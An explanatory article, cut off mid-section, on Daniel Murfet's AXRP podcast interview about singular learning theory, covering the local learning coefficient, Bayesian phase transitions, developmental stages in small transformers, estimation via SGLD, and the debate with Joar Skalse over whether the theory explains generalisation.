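# Daniel Murfet's AXRP interview on singular learning theory and developmental interpretability

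## The interview and the mathematics behind it

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics for models in which different settings of the parameters can give the same predictions. Neural networks are models of this kind, and many theorems of classical statistics do not hold for them. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe built the theory over about twenty years with students and a few collaborators. Hardly anyone outside that group studied it until 2023, when it became popular among researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

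In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the 31st episode of the podcast AXRP (7 May 2024), Daniel Filan asked how singular learning theory had become so popular and what it had to offer. AXRP covers research on existential risk from AI, and Murfet was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne whose ideas lay behind much of the new interest. Filan was curious and a little wary. Jesse Hoogland had once mentioned "this weird math theory" to him at a conference, and Filan had told him to follow his dreams; some time later, everyone seemed to be talking about it.

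Murfet is an algebraic geometer, a mathematician who studies the shapes defined by equations. The Go program AlphaGo and an early paper on scaling laws, which describe how networks improve predictably with more data, persuaded him that deep learning might have "deep scientific content". He opened Watanabe's book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, thought it could not possibly be true, put it away, and came back to it later. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), Murfet, Wei and colleagues urged machine-learning researchers to take up Watanabe's theory.

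Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel emailed Murfet to ask whether SLT had any bearing on alignment. Murfet didn't answer the first email, and when Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet said no. The alignment research that made sense to him as a mathematician seemed far from statistical learning theory. He changed his mind after reading more and reconsidering why he did mathematics. He had wanted to add a brick to a wall that humanity builds slowly, and that motive weakened once he believed machines would soon do the same work for five cents of electricity. By mid-2023 he had preliminary ideas about using SLT to study how structure develops in a network, much as biologists study an embryo.

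*Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) announced a two-week summit on SLT and alignment for that June. After the summit, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), which Murfet co-wrote, turned those ideas into a research agenda. In October, *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced a research organisation to carry it out. Murfet has since given up tenure to direct research at Timaeus, and in 2026 he joined the founding team of Resolution, a larger organisation that brings Timaeus together with alignment researchers from the UK AI Security Institute.

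### Regular and singular models

A statistical model, in this setting, is a rule that turns a list of d numbers w, the parameters, into a probability distribution p(y|x,w) over outputs y given an input x. In a neural network the parameters are the weights. The loss of a parameter on n examples is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right output:

Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w)

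Squared error and cross-entropy, the familiar losses of machine learning, both have this form. Averaging over the true data distribution instead of a finite sample gives the population loss L(w), and Murfet pointed out that this is the function whose geometry matters in the theory.

Bayesian learning starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over all parameters w. After n examples, the posterior gives each w a weight proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nLₙ(w)). Murfet uses "learning process" in SLT to mean how the posterior changes as n grows. Engineers instead train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts a single w to reduce the loss. How closely the two processes agree is an open question.

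Textbook statistics assumes two things about the model. The first is that each distribution comes from only one parameter. The second is that log p(y|x,w) changes at a nonzero mean squared rate as the parameter w moves in any direction. The Fisher information matrix, whose entries are averages of products of its derivatives with respect to w, gives this rate for each direction. Together, the two conditions mean that changing the parameter changes the predictions. A model that meets both is regular, and any other is singular. *The Loss Kernel*, a 2025 paper on interpretability, applies the second condition at each parameter separately, so a model can be regular at one parameter and singular at another. It also stresses that the property is purely geometric and involves no learning.

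In a regular model the posterior behaves simply. It closes in on the best parameter in the shape of an ever narrower Gaussian bell.

Neural networks break both conditions, as a single neuron shows. Suppose the network computes q·ReLU(wx), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. Doubling w and halving q leaves the output the same for every x. The first condition fails because different settings, such as (w, q) = (2, 3) and (6, 1), give the same function. The second fails because at every point there is a direction, raising w and lowering q in proportion, along which the function doesn't change. Murfet and colleagues checked that the Fisher matrix is likewise degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights in feedforward ReLU networks of any size.

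This symmetry alone would not require a new theory. If the true function is a·ReLU(x) with a > 0, the best parameters form the smooth curve wq = a, and replacing the two weights with their product gives a regular model with one parameter. Murfet called this sort of symmetry boring. When a = 0 and the inputs are spread evenly on both sides of zero, the excess loss is proportional to w²q², and the best parameters fill both axes. At the origin, one can move along either axis without raising the loss, but any step that changes both weights raises it. Because the axes cross there, the best parameters do not form a smooth curve, and no relabelling of the weights can change that.

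Murfet called this freedom to move without changing the predictions "degeneracy". He preferred the term to "symmetry", which he thought good enough only as a first approximation. Degeneracy is interesting because it varies across parameter space. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value, whereas the weights of a neuron that affects the output generally have much less freedom. Two solutions to the same problem in the same network can therefore differ greatly in how degenerate they are, and the theory needs a number to measure the difference.

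### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define that number by counting good parameters. Take a local minimum w₀ of the population loss and a small ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Watanabe had proved how such volumes shrink, and the same law holds around a single point:

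V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is always a rational number. The whole number m is the multiplicity. When m equals 1, as it often does in simple cases, the logarithm disappears. A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly and many good parameters are nearby, so the solution is more degenerate.

Murfet's example was a loss that is a sum of squares. With ten parameters and the loss w₁² + … + w₁₀², a parameter is good if it lies in a ball of radius √ε, whose volume scales as (√ε)¹⁰ = ε⁵, so the LLC is 5. If the loss involves only eight of the ten squares, two parameters are free, the minimum is a plane, and the volume scales as ε⁴, so the LLC is 4. Leaving constants aside, at a tolerance of one in ten thousand the volume of good parameters is ten thousand times larger around the second solution. In general, k squares give λ = k/2.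 The coefficients in front of the squares, which describe how sharply the valley curves, affect only the constant c. Murfet and colleagues concluded that people in the long debate over "flat" minima had been measuring the wrong thing, because the number of directions that affect the loss matters more than the curvature along them.

For the two-parameter function w₁² + w₂², the good region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1, again half the number of squares. For w₁²w₂⁴, the condition is |w₁|·w₂² < √ε. Inside the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, this holds for every w₁ when |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), and the range of w₁ that meets the condition narrows as |w₂| increases beyond that. The total area is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the other region has an area of about 0.76.

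The crossing lines of the one-neuron network show the effect of the multiplicity. In the same square, the area where w²q² < ε is 2√ε·log(1/ε) + 4√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The extra logarithm comes from the point where the two lines cross.

The exponent is easy to find when the loss is a product of powers, because the highest power determines it. Most losses don't have this form, but Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities (1964) guarantees that some change of coordinates will turn the loss, patch by patch, into a product of powers. If a coordinate u appears as u^(2k) in the loss, and the change of coordinates stretches volume by a factor u^h, then λ is the smallest value of (h+1)/(2k) over all coordinates and patches. For the disc, substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies areas by |u|. Then k = 1 and h = 1, so λ = 1, as before. The calculation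 is far harder for real architectures. Murfet said that the field used to need about one PhD student per model.

Lau and colleagues explain why this number can be called a complexity by counting bits. Describing a parameter well enough to reach a tolerance ε means singling out the good region from the rest of the ball, and each time the tolerance halves, the description grows by about λ bits. A solution that needs careful tuning therefore takes more bits to describe than one that tolerates imprecision. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) found some support for this interpretation in Pythia, a family of open language models, where the estimated LLC correlated with how far they could compress a model, in some cases linearly. The evidence comes from only one model family, but the correlation is what one would expect if the LLC measures how much precision the weights carry.

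Murfet returned to the point at the end of the interview with an argument from logic. Learning from data imposes constraints on the weights. Requiring that F = 0 *and* G = 0 roughly amounts to adding the two constraints, and requiring that one *or* the other hold amounts to multiplying them, since FG is zero when either factor is. This fits the worked examples, where each square added to a sum raises λ by a half, while in a product like w₁²w₂⁴ only the factor with the highest exponent determines λ. A network that has learned more of the structure in its data must satisfy more conditions at once, so the geometry around its weights is more complex.

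### Accuracy against complexity

The LLC would be a curiosity if it did not also govern where the posterior goes. Take a region of parameter space around w₀ and add up the weight that the prior and the data give to it, which is the integral of φ(w)·exp(−nLₙ(w)) over the region. Minus the logarithm of that total is the free energy Fₙ of the region. Low free energy means a large share of the posterior. Watanabe's central theorem, in its local form, is

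Fₙ = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n + lower-order terms

A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. With n examples, the factor exp(−nLₙ(w)) makes the contribution of any parameter negligible if its loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n. The remaining parameters occupy a volume of roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) when m = 1. Minus the logarithm of that volume is λ·log n, up to a constant.

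The first term penalizes inaccuracy and grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the second penalizes complexity and grows only with the logarithm of that number. Suppose that the finer of Murfet's two solutions (λ = 5) has a loss 0.01 lower than the cruder one (λ = 4). At 200 examples, the finer solution's greater accuracy lowers its free energy by 2 units relative to the cruder one, but its greater complexity raises it by 5.3, so the posterior puts about 27 times more weight on the cruder solution. The two effects balance near 650 examples. At 2,000, the reduction is 20 and the increase is 7.6, so the posterior puts almost no weight on the cruder solution. In SLT, a phase transition is this kind of shift in the posterior from one region to another.

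For a regular model, λ is d/2 everywhere, and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models. Because d is enormous for a deep network, the criterion implies that one should almost never use one. Murfet and colleagues called this argument a "serious mathematical error" because the criterion's derivation assumes a regular model. In a singular model, λ can be far smaller than d/2.

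The formula is asymptotic, and Murfet conceded that the lower-order terms are ones "we don't understand very well". They include the influence of the prior, which was large enough to matter in one small model that his group studied, at the sample sizes they used. The proof also needs a technical assumption about how far the log-probabilities can vary. This assumption holds automatically when the network can represent the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable it is for real data.

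### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute λ for a language model by resolving its singularities. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate it by shaking the network and seeing how much the loss goes up. They start from the trained weights w₀ and take many small steps by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step combines a gradient computed on a small batch of data, a pull back towards w₀ so that the weights do not wander off to some other solution, and a dose of random noise. They record the loss along the way, average it, subtract the loss at the start, and scale the result:

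λ̂ = (n / log n) × [average of Lₙ(w) over the steps − Lₙ(w₀)]

With a million examples, the factor in front is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.01 in the loss would give an estimate of 724. The factor is there because the sampler runs "hot", dividing the usual weight of the data by log n, a choice that Watanabe had shown to recover the free energy to leading order. A loss that is a sum of squares provides a check. Noise at this temperature raises the loss by the same amount in every direction that affects it, however steep, and after scaling each of these directions contributes one half. A sum of eight squares therefore gives an estimate of 4, since directions that don't affect the loss add nothing.

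Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, so the method can be used on large networks. Its justification is incomplete, however. The pull towards w₀ replaces the sharp boundary of the ball in the definition, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that this leaves λ unchanged for a suitable strength of pull. Murfet told Filan that he had been "extremely pessimistic" about estimating the LLC in models with a hundred million parameters, because he thinks probably no one can sample accurately from the posterior of a large network. Susan Wei and Edmund Lau decided to try SGLD anyway. Murfet tentatively suggested that it seemed to work because the LLC may depend on coarse features of the posterior that even a poor sampler can pick up.

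## Whether training passes through stages that the geometry reveals

Murfet told Filan that the one thing to remember about SLT is that Bayesian learning works very differently in singular models, where the theory predicts that the posterior will jump between kinds of solution. He suggested that a network trained by SGD may go through similar changes, since it also sees more and more examples. He said one might predict this if the two processes are alike, but that there was no rigorous justification for the step from one to the other.

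Murfet also allowed that "all sorts of shenanigans" in the lower-order terms of the free energy formula could prevent the posterior's jumps in real systems. A year before the interview, his group had doubted that these jumps happened even in toy models.

### A crossover in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023), which Murfet co-wrote, reports such a jump in one tiny network. The network receives six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, compresses them into two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Nelson Elhage and colleagues designed it in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. One can draw its weights as six arrows in a plane, one per input. Each input also has a bias, a constant that the network adds to the corresponding output.

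Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. This solution has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7. In the 6-gon, the arrows form a hexagon and the network represents all six inputs. The loss drops to 0.04819 and the LLC rises to 8.5. The LLC is 1.5 higher because the hexagon fixes three numbers that the pentagon leaves free (two coordinates of the sixth arrow, and its bias), and each adds one half to the LLC.

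The posterior should move from pentagon to hexagon where their free energies are equal:

n × 0.06874 + 7 log n = n × 0.04819 + 8.5 log n

This simplifies to 0.02055n = 1.5 log n, which holds at about n = 445. Chen and colleagues also included the prior, a normal distribution centred on zero that penalises large weights. The hexagon's weights are larger overall, so the prior adds 2.75 to its free energy relative to the pentagon's and delays the crossing to n = 601. This term vanishes from the theory in the limit, but here it moves the prediction by more than a third, so Murfet's warning about lower-order terms matters in practice at these sample sizes.

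To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior for ten datasets at each sample size and sorted them by shape. The samples shifted from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples, which is the predicted direction. The close numerical match is less secure than it looks, because the losses above leave out the factor of one half that the paper's probability model puts in front of the squared error. With the half restored, the predicted crossing moves to about 1,010 examples, or about 1,320 with the prior. The paper's description of the sampling keeps the half, so as written the prediction and the experiment use different losses.

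Chen and colleagues then trained the same network by SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a four-sided solution to make training likely to encounter several critical points. In about a quarter of 30 runs, the loss dropped from one plateau to another, and the plateaus matched the losses of known polygons. The estimated LLC jumped up at each drop. Murfet's analogy suggests this pattern, but no run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the sampled posterior already favoured hexagons at 1,000 examples.

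The two processes can differ in this way because the posterior can shift its weight between distant regions whatever lies between them, whereas SGD moves step by step and a ridge of high loss can stop it. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed only a one-way link, the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis" that every transition in training has an underlying phase transition of the posterior. Of the eight kinds of transition they saw in training, six fitted the hypothesis. The other two would occur at such small sample sizes that the constant terms determine the result, so the analysis was inconclusive. Even if the hypothesis is right, knowing the posterior's phase transitions isn't enough to predict which of them will occur in training.

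### Stages in small transformers

Nobody can list the critical points of a language model, so in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, again including Murfet, instead estimated the LLC at many points in training and looked for places where it briefly stopped changing. They reasoned that a steady LLC suggests the weights have settled near one kind of solution, and that a rise or fall suggests a change to another kind. To divide training into developmental stages, they smoothed the LLC curve, took its slope against the logarithm of training time, and put a boundary wherever the slope came close to zero. They then looked for what had formed in each stage.

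Their language model had about three million parameters in two layers of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. It went through five stages:

- In the first 900 steps, it learned which word tends to follow which.
- Up to step 6,500, it began to use word order and learned common phrases of three or four words. (Strictly these are tokens, which may be pieces of words.)
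- Up to step 8,500, some heads in the first layer began to attend to the previous word.
- Up to step 17,000, two heads in the second layer became induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern: if B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B after the next A. The model's predictions began to improve with more context.
- After that, Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change.

Murfet said these stages were mostly invisible in the loss curve. Filan objected that they were "a little bit visible". Murfet agreed, but said that without the other results, a story about such small bumps would feel like "tea leaf reading".

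A smaller transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to infer a linear rule from example pairs and apply it to a new input. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to ignore the examples and guess zero, the best guess without them. By step 40,000 it could use the examples. In the next two stages, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, while many weights in its normalisation layers shrank to zero. The fifth stage again showed nothing significant.

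Any curve with flat stretches will yield "stages" by this procedure, so the evidence depends on whether anything else changed between the boundaries. Something else did change in eight of the ten stages, and other training runs gave similar divisions. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues also tried simpler statistics of the loss's curvature, which did not show clear boundaries. However, they already knew where the boundaries were when they searched for changes, and they did not alter the degeneracy to see whether development changed with it.

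The word "drives" in the February 2025 title was therefore too strong, and in that version Hoogland, Wang and colleagues called for future work to establish a causal connection. When they published the study later that year as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), they replaced "drives" with "and" and wrote of "suggestive evidence" that degeneracy and development are linked.

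Hoogland and colleagues also have no full account of the stages in which the LLC fell, which were the third in the language model and the third and fourth in the regression model. In the phase transitions described so far, the posterior moves to a region with a lower loss but a higher LLC. A fall in the LLC is still consistent with the theory, since a lower LLC at the same loss also lowers the free energy. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the shrinking normalisation weights explain part of the fall in the regression model, because the output no longer depends on many of the other parameters.

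### Smooth losses and local transitions

Filan objected that the loss of a large language model falls smoothly, with plateaus and sudden drops appearing only in toy settings and a few special cases, such as the formation of induction heads. He asked whether phase transitions are relevant to real deep learning or just a curiosity of the Bayesian theory.

Murfet answered that he didn't know, but guessed that transitions are mostly local, confined to some of the weights and some of the data, and that only a few are large enough to show in the loss. A large model learns many things at once, so one part may be stuck at a critical point for some structure while another memorises the names of US presidents, and the memorisation keeps the total loss falling. He mentioned preliminary results on GPT-2 Small, which has about 160 million parameters, where the stages looked broadly similar to those of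 the small model.

Part of the guess can be tested by freezing every weight except those of a single attention head, treating the result as a model in its own right, and estimating its LLC. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) did this for all 16 heads of the two-layer language model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. The heads' LLC curves over training started out alike and then diverged. Heads with the same job had curves of similar shape, with turning points at similar times, and a standard clustering algorithm given only the curves grouped the heads by function. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as the induction heads, ended with lower LLCs than heads that memorised many phrases.

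Wang and colleagues then changed the data as well as the weights. The two induction heads had nearly the same LLC on ordinary text, but one was clearly higher on code, so they predicted that it had specialised in patterns common in code. When they disabled each head in turn, the model's predictions that suffered most without the higher-LLC head did involve more punctuation and syntax than those that suffered most without the other.

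This is good evidence that different parts of a network develop on different schedules and that the LLC can detect this. It doesn't yet answer Filan's objection, which was about large models, because the study used the same small model in which the stages had already appeared. For large models, the first question is whether the LLC estimates mean anything.

### How far to trust the estimates

Researchers can check an estimate of the LLC only where they know the true value. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi worked out that value for deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together, and Zach Furman and Edmund Lau used her result to test the sampling method, SGLD. Murfet reported that the estimates were relatively accurate in networks with up to 100 million parameters, which surprised him. The estimates also jumped, as they should, when these networks moved from one stage to the next.

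Murfet cautioned against reading too much into the result for deep linear networks, which are special and in some important ways less degenerate than ordinary networks. He said "we have basically no idea" whether the values are right for language models, and that they most likely are not. He trusted changes in the estimate more than its absolute value, and did not expect a theoretical advance to settle the question for larger models soon. Wang and colleagues likewise cannot vouch for the values, but they have reason to think the estimates rank attention heads correctly.

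Without true values, researchers can still compare the estimate with another measure of complexity. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals and colleagues did this for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each checkpoint's weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5, then compared that level of rounding with the checkpoint's estimated LLC. Checkpoints with higher estimated LLCs needed finer rounding to stay within the same loss increase. Over a large part of training, a straight line relating the two measures accounted for 98% of the variation, though the researchers left the remaining checkpoints out of the fit.

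The link rests on the idea that each halving of the tolerance ε costs about λ bits. Urdshals and colleagues spread these bits over d weights by matching the volume of one cell of the rounding grid to that of the region of good parameters, so that each weight needs about

(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) bits

The argument is informal, as Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge, and a cell of the right volume can have the wrong shape. In Murfet's example of a loss with eight squares and two free parameters, the eight parameters that matter need a spacing of about √ε. An evenly spaced grid must use that spacing for the other two as well, so it needs the same precision as if all ten mattered. The LLC and the required precision also both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate. The result makes it unlikely that the estimates are noise, but it is weaker evidence that they can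 date a particular change in a particular part of the model.

Ji, Wang and Sun took up that narrower question in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026). They used Pythia-1B, whose developers released 154 checkpoints from its training. The task, which has a known solution, was to predict the next closing bracket in a string of nested brackets. They first located the mechanism without any geometry, by disabling the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 larger blocks called MLPs) and seeing what stopped working. They assigned 26 of these components to a five-step circuit that reads the brackets, tracks which are open and selects the right one to close. When they erased the information about open brackets from the components that wrote it, accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Erasing random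 information of the same size left accuracy near 60%.

Ji and colleagues' main result is that each component's Fisher trace tended to change from one checkpoint to the next in step with the damage done by disabling that component. The Fisher information is the rate at which predictions change as the weights move, and the Fisher trace is its sum over all directions, up to a factor of one half. After they controlled for loss, weight size and training step, the median rank correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components.

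Most of that correlation reflected a trend across the whole model. Comparing a component's Fisher trace with the typical damage across all components, instead of its own damage, gave a correlation of 0.50. The trace over training is therefore a good guide to changes in the model as a whole, but of little use for identifying which component matters.

How this bears on the LLC depends on a setting of the estimator. If the loss near the trained weights is quadratic, a direction with curvature μ contributes

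½ × sμ / (1 + sμ)

to the estimate, where s grows with the weight given to the loss and with the distance the sampler may roam. When sμ is small everywhere, the sum is just the Fisher trace multiplied by s. When s is large, every direction that matters contributes about one half, as in the LLC of a sum of squares.

Ji and colleagues sampled the LLC estimate at the final checkpoint, with a small s. The estimate correlated at 0.64 with the damage from disabling each component, but it ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (0.997), so at this setting it added almost nothing. On brackets in natural text, the correlation with damage dropped to 0.16. When they changed how far they perturbed each weight, these two correlations became 0.86 and 0.56, since the estimate depends on the coordinates.

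For large s they computed the count of directions from the Fisher information at every checkpoint. This count is the quantity closest to the LLC as the theory defines it. It carried some information about individual components, since its changes correlated at 0.40 with a component's own damage and at only 0.13 with the typical damage. But for the 26 components of the circuit, the correlation with their own damage was 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that a component in the circuit grows more important by acting more strongly along directions that already matter, which doesn't change the count. The count also kept rising as they increased s, so no setting gave a definite LLC. Terms beyond the quadratic made up a tiny fraction of the estimate as long as the sampler stayed where predictions hardly changed.

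Ji and colleagues ran SGLD with the usual settings on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints. The weights typically moved three to seven times their own size by the end of a run, and none of the 48 runs at any setting ended in the region where predictions were preserved. Nearly all the estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. When the pull on the weights was strong enough to hold them in place, the data had almost no influence on where the sampler went.

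This makes it harder to interpret the estimates as local geometry, though it may not apply to every earlier result. Urdshals and colleagues used a version of SGLD that adapts its steps to each weight, and Hoogland and colleagues reported stable estimates in their much smaller models when the pull was strong enough.

The wandering sampler still gave some useful information. In a separate sweep over all the checkpoints, with an even weaker pull, the SGLD estimate correlated with how well the model tracked the distance back to the last open bracket (0.46 after the usual controls), and none of the local measures did. For changes from one checkpoint to the next, however, the correlation was 0.02. Murfet advised trusting changes over absolute values, but here the estimate followed the slow trend and missed the timing, which is needed to place the boundary of a stage. Ji and colleagues tested one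 model on one artificial task, and nobody has yet run the same comparison in a model of this size on a structure that forms suddenly, such as an induction head.

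## Whether the theory explains how networks generalise

A network generalises if it does well on examples that were not in its training data. Filan had heard people use SLT to explain this in a single step, saying that degeneracy lowers a network's effective number of parameters and that this is why it generalises. He thought this was the kind of story one tells "when one feels excitable", and asked what the theory implies. Murfet called the matter subtle. One of Watanabe's theorems links the learning coefficient to generalisation, but in a Bayesian sense that differs from the one engineers use.

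### The λ/n theorem

A Bayesian doesn't pick one parameter. To predict y from x, one takes the prediction of every parameter, weights each by the posterior, and averages them. The Bayesian generalisation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and this average, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. After n examples, its expected value is approximately

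(lowest achievable error) + λ/n

where λ is the learning coefficient at the best parameters.

The free energy formula shows where λ/n comes from. The probability that the averaged prediction gives to the next example equals the total weight of all parameters after n + 1 examples divided by their total weight after n. The negative logarithm of this probability is therefore Fₙ₊₁ − Fₙ, the rise in the free energy of the whole parameter space. The term λ·log n contributes λ·(log(n+1) − log n) to that rise, which is close to λ/n. The lower-order terms might change by just as much, so this isn't a proof, but Watanabe proved the result.

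A regular model with a million parameters has λ = 500,000, so after a million examples its expected error is about 0.5 above the minimum. For a singular model of the same size with λ = 1,000, the difference is only 0.001.

Nobody can compute the averaged prediction for a large network, and engineers instead measure the test error of one trained network. The Gibbs generalisation error is closer to this test error. It is the error on new data of a single parameter drawn from the posterior, averaged over many draws. The excess is (λ + ν)/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the losses on individual examples vary across the posterior.

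A network trained by SGD isn't a draw from the posterior, and Murfet didn't know whether the endpoints of many training runs resemble such draws.

### Skalse's criticism

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse, who had worked on generalisation himself, was willing to grant the link between SGD and the posterior. But he thought SLT failed to explain generalisation even for a perfect Bayesian.

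A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points should predict poorly everywhere else. Yet a network with 500,000 weights, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, classifies new digits well. Redundant weights can't be the whole reason, because such a network can often fit randomly assigned labels too. Training must somehow favour simple functions among the many that fit the data. Skalse argued that SLT doesn't explain this, because a solution with a low LLC need not be a simple function.

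His example was a learner with 15 parameters that produces polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The only data point is (1, 1), and both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit it. Skalse claimed that x⁴, the more complex solution, has the lower LLC because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, so this learner would favour complexity.

The example doesn't have this property. The parameters must meet five conditions to represent x⁴, because the first four coefficients must be zero and the last must be one. They must also meet five conditions to represent the constant 1, so each solution leaves ten directions free. When each function in turn is taken as the true one, each coefficient adds one half to λ whether its target is zero or one, so λ is 5/2 for both. The multiplicity m breaks the tie. It is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, which slightly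 favours the constant. If the loss includes only the single data point, every solution has λ = 1/2.

His point does hold for a slightly different learner, f(x) = u³x + vx⁴. If the true function is x, the loss near the solution behaves like a sum of two squares, so λ = 1. If the true function is x⁴, u must be zero and the loss behaves like u⁶ + (v − 1)², so λ = 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. The λ/n theorem then implies that this learner's excess error is a third smaller when the true function is x⁴ than when it is x, although most people would call x the simpler function.

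Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which function in Skalse's example had the lower LLC, but he agreed that someone could build such a learner. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes a function, and it doesn't depend on the learner. The LLC measures how much information it takes to refine an almost correct parameter within a particular model, so the same function can have a high LLC in one architecture and a low one in another.

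Murfet then separated two questions that people conflate. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, when classical criteria imply that it shouldn't. He thought SLT came close to answering this, apart from doubts about the large-n limit, the technical assumptions and the gap between Bayesian error and test error. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about. He said SLT gave no deep reason for this. Any answer must involve something specific to neural networks, and the theory had only a few results of that kind, for small networks and deep linear ones.

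Skalse said this was exactly his criticism and added a note to his post recommending Murfet's version. Murfet also accepted that some popular posts on SLT had let readers believe the theory explained why neural networks generalise, and said he had met people who believed it. FAR.AI's summary of Hoogland's 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* still opens with the claim that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize".

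Skalse also conceded that his polynomial learner was pathological, that a low LLC probably does go with simplicity in neural networks, and that SLT could be useful for studying phase transitions. He accepted that Murfet had nontrivially reduced the question of why networks generalise on natural data to the question of why λ and ν are low there.

They still disagreed about where to look for that explanation. Skalse preferred to study the map from parameters to functions directly. He believed that in neural networks, simple functions have exponentially more parameter settings than complicated ones, and that SGD behaves roughly like a random choice among the settings that fit the data. He argued that if this is right, the machinery of SLT isn't needed. His complaint that SLT "abstracts away" from this map is only partly fair. The theorems hold for almost any map, but the value of λ depends on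 the map, as the two polynomial learners show.

The discussion under his post includes one possible explanation of this kind. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generates the data and a network with four learns it. The learner has a spare neuron, which creates extra degeneracy and lowers the LLC of the best solution. Wide networks would then need less data to learn what a narrow network could produce. Skalse answered that this assumes the world resembles a small neural network, which is much of what needed explaining.

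### Memorising and generalising solutions

Modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime p) is a good test because networks can solve it in two different ways. They often memorise the training examples first and only much later, quite suddenly, start to answer new ones correctly, a phenomenon called grokking. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) asked whether the LLC distinguishes the two solutions in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*.

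They used a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input, and calculated its LLC exactly under certain conditions. Each neuron in use adds (3p − 1)/2 to the LLC, up to a ceiling; when p = 53, that is 79 per neuron. A solution that uses fewer distinct neurons therefore has a lower LLC. In their account, the memorising solution has a higher LLC than the generalising one, and the LLC they estimated during training tracked the start of generalisation.

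This is the kind of result specific to neural networks that Murfet had said was missing, but it covers only a single artificial task. The formula for the memorising solution also depends on an approximation in which the first layer hardly changes early in training. Cullen and colleagues note that the LLC ranks solutions that fit the data equally well but doesn't determine when SGD will move from one to the other, which may take a very long time.

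### Short versus simple

Murfet agreed with Skalse that the LLC and description length can differ, and he thought this mattered for AI risk. Some arguments that training might produce dangerous systems start from what is known about distributions over computer programs, where shorter programs get more weight. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger had written about these arguments, and Murfet thought neither would claim they were ironclad. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had criticised them, and Murfet thought both sides were partly right. In *Simple versus Short* (Murfet, 2024), he identified one step he considered unjustified: inferring that the posterior favours short descriptions because it favours simple solutions.

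In the easiest cases, a shorter program does have a lower LLC. If a program needs k symbols on its code tape and a mistake in any of them spoils the result, the loss is roughly a sum of k squares, so the LLC, λ, is k/2. Murfet then considered a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, that reads its code with some randomness. Each symbol becomes a probability distribution over symbols, so the code can vary smoothly and has a loss landscape like a network's.

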